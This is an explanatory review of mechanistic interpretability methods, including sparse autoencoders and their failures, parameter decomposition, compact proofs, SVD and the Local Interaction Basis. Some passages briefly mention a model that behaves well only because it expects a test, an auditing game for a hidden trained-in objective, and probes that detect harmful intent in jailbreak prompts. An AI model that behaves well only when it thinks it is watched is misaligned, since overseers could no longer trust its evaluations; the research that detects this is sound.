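# Parameter decomposition, compact proofs and heuristic explanation: new attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks

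## Reverse-engineering a neural network: the goal and the basic terms

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the algorithm it ends up running. Training finds that algorithm by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and the resulting network can work very well without anyone knowing how. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared recovering the algorithm to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

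Neural networks can learn odd algorithms. Researchers found that a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, where a person would add and carry. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason to look inside networks, because good answers reveal little about the method that produced them. They define understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Ambitious work in the field aims for the first of these, through an account of the learned algorithm complete enough to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

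Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends this aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) but concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of "full understanding". Gao mainly argues that some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, a model may produce the same outputs whether it behaves well because it shares its developers' aims or because it expects a test. A commenter replied that no human can hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't help much, because each answer still depends on no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturning it. This objection is serious and has led some researchers to settle for practical goals instead.

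### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a series of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The intermediate lists are called activations, and they change with the input. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the network learns in training, and they stay fixed while it runs.

A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of weights, then applies a nonlinearity to each number in the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if the matrix has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) and the incoming activations are (1, −1), the multiplication gives 3·1 + 1·(−1) = 2 and 0·1 + 2·(−1) = −2, so the ReLU passes on (2, 0). Most layers also add a learned constant, the bias, before the nonlinearity. Without nonlinearities, a deep network could compute nothing that a single layer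 couldn't, because a chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one.

The simplest kind of matrix has rank one. Two vectors define it: a direction v that it reads and a direction u that it writes. Let v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 1). Their outer product, written uvᵀ, is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). To apply it to activations x, take the dot product of v with x, which measures how much of x lies along v, and multiply u by the result. For x = (3, 1), the dot product is 4 and the output is (8, 4). For x = (1, −1), the dot product is 0 and the output is (0, 0). *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats such a matrix as a small mechanism in its own right, in which v determines what information it picks up and u determines what it passes on.

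Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. The W above is the matrix just described plus a second one, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), that reads the direction (1, −1) and writes the same direction. Only the first matrix contributes to the output on the input (1, 1), and only the second on (1, −1). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation about real networks, which appear not to use all of their weights on every input. It assumes the same is true of mechanisms. This is reasonable, because a network that used every mechanism equally on every input would have no separable parts to find.

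This split is not unique. W is also the sum of a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0) and a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), and it can be split in infinitely many other ways. The matrix alone doesn't determine which split is the right one.

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each token, called the residual stream. Two types of layer alternate. Each layer reads from the stream through a matrix and writes to it by adding its result, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers wrote.

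Attention layers move information between tokens. If a sentence mentions a princess and needs a pronoun five words later, attention has to bring the relevant fact forward. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from. The head multiplies a query vector for the current token by a key vector for every token it can attend to, and the larger the product, the more attention that token gets. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those tokens and how it writes the copy into the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are entirely separable, and much later work on attention relies on this separation.

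The other type is the MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. One matrix expands the stream into a longer list, typically four times as long. A nonlinearity then acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the stream's size. The entries of the longer list are the neurons.

### Taking a network apart

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, which apply to engines as well as networks. The first step, decomposition, breaks the object into simpler parts. In the second, description, the researcher forms a hypothesis about what each part does, usually by looking at which inputs activate it and what changes downstream when it is active. The third step, validation, tests the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails, the researcher revises the description or decomposes the network differently.

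The standard test is ablation, which means removing a part or scaling it down and checking whether the output changes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model barely depends on its neuron, even though that neuron does detect French text.

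The units that engineers use to build a network are a poor guide to the units of the algorithm it has learned. Whole layers are too coarse to help. Neurons were the obvious parts to start with, because the nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each one individually. The residual stream has no such special units, since one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the network's behavior. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits them. Attention heads have the same problem, and some attention computations are spread over several heads. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the pieces they found in attention layers typically spanned more than one head.

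### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that networks store more features than they can keep fully separate. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. The working assumption is that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. If a network represents more than two features there, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up traces of others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the traces are called interference.

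In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed superposition in a very small network. They trained the network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with a ReLU at the end, and varied how often the features were absent. When the features were always present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

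Rarity matters because features can interfere with each other when they are present together. In a regular pentagon, the five feature directions lie 72 degrees apart, and each feature can be measured by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. If one feature is present with value 1, its measurement is 1, its two neighbours' are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each measurement and applying a ReLU leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are both present with value 1, they partly cancel, so each has a measurement of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has one of 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then set both real features to zero and leave the absent one at 0.31.

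The scheme works only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five features is independently present on 10% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. The network performs better with those errors than it would if it left out three features. Every arrangement of the five directions causes some interference. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between the directions, and for five features in two dimensions the pentagon's total equals that bound.

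The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a residual stream with thousands of dimensions could in principle hold an enormous number of features. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

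### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a network holds its features in superposition, one can try to recover their directions from the activations. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network trained on the activations of the network under study. An encoder multiplies the activations h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity, which gives a much longer list of numbers called latents. A decoder then tries to rebuild h as a sum of learned directions, each weighted by its own latent. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activations and also penalises or limits the number or size of the latents in use. The SAE therefore has to rebuild each set of activations from a few directions out of a large dictionary.

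In the pentagon example, a good SAE would have five latents, one per feature. Its encoder would measure along each direction, subtract a threshold and apply a ReLU, as in the arithmetic above, but without being given the directions or their number in advance. Dictionaries for language models are far larger. Shi and colleagues mention one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active.

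An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the network gets from one place to the next. A transcoder tries to describe that step for an MLP layer. It has the same two stages as an SAE, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Each latent reads a direction in the input and writes a direction in the output, which makes it much easier to trace influence between layers. The direct effect of one latent on a later one is the first latent's activation on the present input multiplied by a fixed number, the overlap between the direction the first latent writes and the direction the later one reads. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the input of one MLP layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and all later MLP layers.

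However, the fixed number describes the transcoder that replaces the layer. It applies to the original network only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the layer closely, and only if it computes its results in the same way. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to particular positions.

### Three new routes

By 2025, researchers had found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) left large reconstruction errors and that their features kept splitting as the dictionaries grew. Some researchers who still wanted a full account of neural networks had begun to look for a different unit of analysis.

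Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, at the interpretability company Goodfire, decompose a network's weights themselves. Their *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Subcomponents that act together, possibly in different layers, form a component, which is a candidate mechanism. The subcomponents have to add up to the original weights, and as few of them as possible should matter on any one input. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes a test on a toy network with five features in two dimensions. Given twenty subcomponents, the method used five, one for each feature's direction, and shrank the other fifteen to almost nothing. The newest version, from 2026, handles a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

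Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and their colleagues focus more on how to grade an explanation than on what the parts are. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses proofs to do this. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers turn an explanation into a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower limit on its accuracy. Running the network on every possible input always gives such a guarantee. A good explanation makes it possible to get one with much less computation, and the closer the guarantee is to the true accuracy, the more faithful the explanation. The group tried this on one-layer transformers, without MLP layers, that pick the largest of several numbers.

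The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI alignment theory, gives up the guarantee that proofs provide. It uses heuristic explanations, which are formal descriptions of a network's structure that an algorithm uses to estimate how the network behaves on average. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* returns to the same largest-number network and estimates the error terms that the proofs had bounded, which gives figures much closer to the network's true accuracy. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC accepts that a heuristic explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. The aim is "full, algorithmic understanding", which does not require a person to understand anything, so the objection that no human could hold all the detail does not apply. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who has returned as executive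 director, describes the intended use as finding explanations for what a network does in training and using them to predict how it will behave elsewhere.

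## Why sparse autoencoders stalled

Researchers initially hoped that a large enough SAE would list every feature in a network, and that they could then go through the list to check, for example, that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this plan assumes there is a single correct list. Their experiments suggest that SAEs do not find one, and other researchers have run into four further problems. People who still use SAEs have a reply to each of these five problems, but several of the replies involve giving up on a complete list.

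### 1. The parts depend on the dictionary size and the random seed

Researchers must choose how many latents an SAE has, and the choice changes what it finds. With more latents, a broad latent is often replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, one latent for mathematics may become separate latents for algebra and geometry. Feature splitting does little harm on its own, because the narrower latents are still easy to recognise.

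Feature absorption is a worse problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but in a sample prompt it was active on every such word except "short", where a latent specific to "short" was active instead. The direction that the "short" latent writes overlaps with the direction for starting with S about a fifth as much as the main latent's does. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it supplied roughly the same amount of first-letter information. Once the researchers removed the overlapping part, ablating the "short" latent had no significant effect on the model's answer about the word's first letter.

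The sparsity penalty causes this. Whenever the feature "short" is present, so is "starts with S". Suppose the two features are at right angles and each has strength 1. With one latent for each feature, both latents are active and their activations add up to 2. A single latent that points along the diagonal between them needs an activation of only √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the merged latent has a lower penalty, so training favours it, and the "starts with S" latent stays off when the word is "short".

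Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more of it in the wider and sparser ones. So a latent that seems to detect deception may not be active on every deceptive text.

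In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is a right dictionary size. They call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its parts don't break down further). They took eight SAEs of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that lowered the smaller SAE's error carried information that SAE had lacked, while one that raised the error duplicated something it already represented. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, so the smallest was far from complete.

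Larger SAEs have the opposite fault, because a single latent can stand for a combination of simpler features. For example, six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have one latent for each of the nine combinations and activate only that one. The sparsity penalty favours this even though it adds no information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a first SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke down the direction for Albert Einstein, for example, into parts such as science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for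 guessing. This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it doesn't fully account for what they are made of.

Even at a fixed size, the latents an SAE learns depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired up the latents as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions nearly matched. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each one appeared in none of the others, and some of these had good descriptions. An older type of SAE, which uses a ReLU and a penalty on the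 size of the activations, was more stable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the best reply so far. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This count is more lenient, because only the decoder directions had to match, and the dictionary was smaller. The latents that almost never reappeared also mattered much less. They were active less often than the stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate, and this still did much less damage to the model's predictions. The researchers also pooled latents from several runs and kept the most stable, which produced steadier SAEs that reconstructed the activations about as well as before.

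Some new designs are also meant to reduce absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, includes a version of the first-letter test, and *Tree SAE* (2026) applies a test of this kind to an SAE designed to learn hierarchies of features. As of 2026, the instability looks less serious for someone who needs only the main features of a layer, but it remains serious for anyone who wants all of them. A rare feature hardly affects the average error, but it could be the one that matters for safety.

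### 2. The reconstruction loses performance and leaves a remainder

An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly. To see how much the errors matter, researchers replace the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the network predicts text. Leo Gao and colleagues did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) with their SAE of 16 million latents for GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

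The comparison with computing power is more informative than the more common measure, which compares the damage from using the SAE's reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the same SAE preserved 98.2% of the performance, but setting the whole residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The computing-power figure is now dated because it describes an old model, but it shows how much a seemingly small error can matter.

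Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but in the limit they have one latent for every data point, which gives perfect reconstruction without explaining anything. Some of the error may also remain however large the dictionary gets. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the SAE error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Random noise would be less predictable. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones.

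The unpredictable half of the error is more worrying because, in the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active latents held fixed. If this continues, as Engels and colleagues expect, no dictionary would be large enough to eliminate it. An SAE trained on this part of the error reconstructed its target less well and gave less interpretable latents than one trained on the predictable part. The unpredictable error also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

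Defenders of SAEs can reply that the predictable part of the error probably contains features that a bigger dictionary would learn. Better methods may also reduce the rest. Engels and colleagues shrank it somewhat by using the output of SAEs at earlier layers, although choosing the latents' activations more carefully barely helped. Researchers can also add the error as an extra term, so that the sum exactly matches the original activations, but Sharkey and colleagues object that this term contains everything the SAE failed to explain. The gap remained in 2026, when researchers training SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B reported that a good one explained 85% of the variance.

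### 3. They describe activations instead of the computation

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) traces this problem to the training objective, which concerns one layer's activations "with no reference to the maps that produced it or will consume it". The SAE is trained only on the activations that a particular set of texts produces, so its dictionary partly describes those texts.

The choice of training text can make a large difference to which latents an SAE learns. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on a model's refusal of harmful requests. SAEs trained on the model's activations for ordinary text generally had no good latent for refusal, while SAEs trained on the same model's activations for chats did.

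*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which removed the learned computation. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, then used the description to judge which words in other texts activated that latent. In the largest model, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained one, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. The scores fell almost to chance in a control where each word got a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

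The likely explanation is that language already has a sparse structure, which even a random network passes on to the SAE. SAEs do find different things in trained and random networks, but a good description score isn't enough to show the difference. In the later layers of the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they responded to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

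Transcoders address the objection by predicting a layer's output from its input, but they apply their own nonlinearities to their own latents, so they can compute a different function from the layer. Suppose that a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and that x₁ and x₂ are never negative in the training data. A transcoder with one latent for each could compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which gives the same results on all of that data. On the input (2, −1), however, the neuron gives 1 and the transcoder gives 2. Low error on familiar text can't rule out such a difference, and an explanation would be most useful on unfamiliar inputs.

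Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, accepts most of this. He treats SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering" that links the clusters only loosely to the model's mechanisms, and argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already. On this view, researchers can use an SAE or a transcoder to form a hypothesis, then test it with an ablation in the original network. This is a sensible way to work, but it doesn't describe the computation itself, and in 2026 the standard SAE objective still has no term for that computation.

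### 4. "Feature" has no agreed definition, and some features are not single directions

Researchers use "feature" for a property of the input, for a direction in activation space, and for whatever an SAE latent responds to. Sharkey and colleagues say that satisfying formal definitions are elusive, even though the purpose of SAEs is to find features. Without a definition, nobody can say what a complete list of features would contain or check an SAE against it.

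SAEs in effect define a feature as one direction with a strength. Some of what networks represent doesn't fit this definition. Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of SAE latents for GPT-2 that together trace a circle when the text names a day of the week. Engels and colleagues cite similar circles in larger models. They also cite onion-like features in small recurrent networks, and these features do not lie in any linear subspace.

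For example, a network might represent the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. An SAE could use seven latents, one per day, with one active at a time. It could also use four latents that point right, left, up and down. The day at 51 degrees would then activate the right latent at 0.62 and the up latent at 0.78. Rotating all four directions by the same angle gives another dictionary that reconstructs the days perfectly. None of these dictionaries shows that the days form a circle, or that Monday follows Sunday. The network could use that structure to work out the day three days later, by rotating the circle.

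This may also explain some of the dependence on random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the region of activation space they jointly covered did. In a test with artificial features that filled a low-dimensional region, SAEs found the region but divided it up differently from run to run. In GPT-2, the region effectively spanned about 60% of the activation space's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. A region that large is still far from a set of simple circles that someone could name.

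One response is to make the weaker claim that many useful features are directions. This seems true, since simple classifiers can read such features from the activations and researchers can steer models by adding them. It is enough for many practical purposes, but not for a complete account. Another response is to build the SAE from subspaces instead of single directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests an SAE of this kind for feature absorption. Such designs can represent a feature whose values lie on a circle, but they can't settle what a feature is, because someone still has to decide which directions belong together.

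### 5. On practical tasks, they often lose to simpler methods

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were still the best tool available despite these faults. They compared SAEs with a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safeguards). A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled activations.

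The team expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up quirks of its training data. To test this, the team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with different jailbreaks. Both sets also included prompts that contained a harmful request but asked the model only to do something harmless with it, such as count its words or repeat it in capitals. All the classifiers read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

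The linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 1.0 on the familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

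The SAEs also lost relevant information, though the loss barely showed on familiar data. On the training prompts, a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored only about 0.001 lower than one trained on the originals. On unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the SAEs that had further training.

This result covers one concept in one model, and the team did not consider it decisive by itself. Together with other groups' negative results, it led them to give SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues pointed out that several earlier successes each rested on a single example. They tested classifiers on many datasets. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding SAEs to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work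 on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used random baselines instead. It first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

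They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts kept random. In the most successful version, the decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The table compares this version with ordinary SAEs.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latents' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
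| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The requirement to stay "close" was loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a unit vector a component of length 0.6 in a completely new direction, so the SAEs could still learn a good deal. SAEs whose directions could not move at all explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing. But their classification accuracy matched that of ordinary SAEs in at least one setting, which is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of current tests, not as a verdict against SAEs. As of 2026, a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a network uses.

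Marks objects to using probing as a test. Even a perfect SAE might not make a better classifier, because a linear probe is trained on the labels and can fit exactly what they describe. A commenter in the same discussion added that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the human one. An SAE that found the model's version would do worse on human labels but might better predict what the model will do. This suggests a fairer test, such as predicting whether the model will refuse. But a researcher on the DeepMind side replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so failing at it still counts against SAEs.

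The strongest case for SAEs is that they can find things nobody had thought to label. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe. They also see promise in using SAEs to audit models and debug strange behaviour. Here too, simpler methods have matched SAEs in some cases. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets without SAEs. Marks's team ran an auditing game, in which investigators look for a hidden objective that researchers have trained into a model, and later found that semantic search was a good baseline for it.

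Marks sees more value in using SAEs to remove an unwanted concept when no data isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had come to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to remove the gender information without any labels for gender. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, which Marks takes as a sign that the task was too easy, not that the idea is wrong. Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise often, since people could put the same effort into collecting the missing data. Marks accepts that many people had wanted SAEs to give an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation, and that those people "probably do have a big update to make".

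## Earlier searches for a better basis, 2022 to 2024

A basis is a set of directions for describing a list of numbers. If two neurons have activations 3 and 1, the same point can be described as 2.83 and 1.41 along the two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1) scaled to length 1. A basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, while an SAE's dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has many more.

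Neurons can be polysemantic because of superposition, or because a network's features don't line up with its neurons. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the second, simpler explanation, in which a network has no more features than dimensions. If it were true, finding the right basis would be enough to separate the features.

### Singular vectors of the weights

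A weight matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) picks one of them. It writes the matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The directions v that the pieces read are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the directions u that they write. The singular values σ give the strength of each piece, largest first. If no two singular values are equal, the split is unique.

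In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the SVD to GPT-2 Medium. They decomposed both matrices of each MLP layer and the product of each attention head's value and output matrices. GPT-2 makes its predictions by comparing the final residual stream with a vector for every token. To interpret a singular direction, Millidge and Black compared it with the same vectors and listed the tokens that matched best.

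Many of the lists had a clear theme. In one late attention head, separate directions matched words about writing, recordings, newspapers and Twitter. Lists from random matrices had no theme. Millidge and Black labelled 960 MLP directions by hand and found more readable ones in later layers than in early ones. They also subtracted the piece for "fire" from one head, which made the model less likely to give that word when it was the expected answer. But a single edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many layers did similar work.

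The SVD's right-angle requirement is a serious restriction. Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) again, and suppose that the network uses it as two mechanisms. One reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 1), and the other reads and writes (1, −1). The two write directions are not at right angles, so the SVD cannot return this split. It gives the read directions (0.88, 0.47) and (−0.47, 0.88), each 17 degrees from the read direction of one of the mechanisms. On the input (1, 1), only one mechanism is active, but both SVD pieces contribute to the output.

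The SVD also gives no more pieces than the matrix's rank, which is 64 for a head in GPT-2 Medium. When two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can mix their directions. The SVD uses no data, so it can't show which pieces matter on which inputs. A readable list of tokens is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction as a unit.

Researchers still use the SVD. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) found signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, so looking only at the largest misses some structure. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) recommends the SVD for MLP layers because, unlike SAEs and transcoders, it needs no training, although the pieces it produces are still orthogonal.

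### Degeneracy in the loss landscape

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, started from a different problem. Neural networks are degenerate, meaning that many settings of their weights produce the same behaviour. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the third always equals the sum of the other two. Adding 5 to each of a next-layer neuron's weights on the first two and subtracting 5 from its weight on the third then leaves its output unchanged. The individual weights are therefore partly arbitrary, and Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this obscures the network's computation.

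The loss landscape is the training loss pictured as a height above every possible setting of the weights. Degeneracy makes its valleys broad. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of degenerate models, measures this breadth by how fast the volume of settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε falls. In simple cases, this volume is proportional to ε^λ. If a network has N weights, N_free of them don't affect the loss, and the loss is quadratic in the rest, then λ = (N − N_free)/2, so 2λ is the number of weights that matter.

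Bushnaq and colleagues changed this theory in two ways. They replaced the training loss with the difference between a network's outputs and those of the original network, because two networks can have the same loss but behave differently. They also kept ε above zero, because a trained network contains noise that an explanation should ignore.

They identified three sources of degeneracy:

- The activations may never vary along some direction, so the weights that read it are free to change.
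- Later layers may ignore some direction, so the weights that write to it have no effect, at least for small changes.
- Two ReLU neurons may be on for exactly the same inputs. They then act as a single linear block, and the weights before and after them can change in ways that cancel out.

They also argued that degeneracy might favour networks made of separate modules. When modules interact, changes that are harmless separately may do damage together. Separate modules avoid this, so, other things being equal, they leave more ways to change the network without harm. They accepted that this could fail in practice, for example if most good solutions are not modular.

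### The Local Interaction Basis

If degeneracy obscures the computation, a description that leaves out the free directions should be easier to read. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is an attempt at such a description. It removes the first two sources of degeneracy and works backwards from the end of the network:

1. At the last layer, use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the activations vary along them.
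2. Go back one layer. Apply PCA there, drop the directions with almost no variance and rescale the others to a variance of 1.
3. For every input in the dataset, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to this layer's directions. Average JᵀJ over the dataset and use its eigenvectors as the new directions.
4. Drop any direction whose eigenvalue is zero, and multiply each of the others by the square root of its eigenvalue. Then repeat from step 2 for the layer before.

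The rescaling in step 2 leaves the activations equally spread in every direction, and they stay that way after the rotation in step 3. For example, suppose a layer's activations have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A, which has no effect on the next layer, and 1 along direction B, which the next layer doubles. PCA ranks A first. After the rescaling, J is (0, 2), so JᵀJ has eigenvalues 0 for A and 4 for B. The LIB drops A and keeps B, scaled by 2.

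Once every layer has a basis, the researchers measure how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer. They then remove the weakest interactions until performance starts to drop. In a good basis, few interactions should remain.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the LIB with plain PCA on five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Between the attention and MLP layers, 14 PCA features seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with three LIB features. The LIB also needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but in only three across the MLP layer. Its features were no more likely than PCA's to correspond to a single frequency of the Fourier algorithm that these networks use.

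The results were better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified under half of the photographs correctly. In one of them, 25 interactions between each pair of layers preserved nearly all of the accuracy. The LIB found a direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct group, which raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. The edit supplies part of the answer, so accuracy should rise somewhat if the direction does represent the distinction between animals and vehicles.

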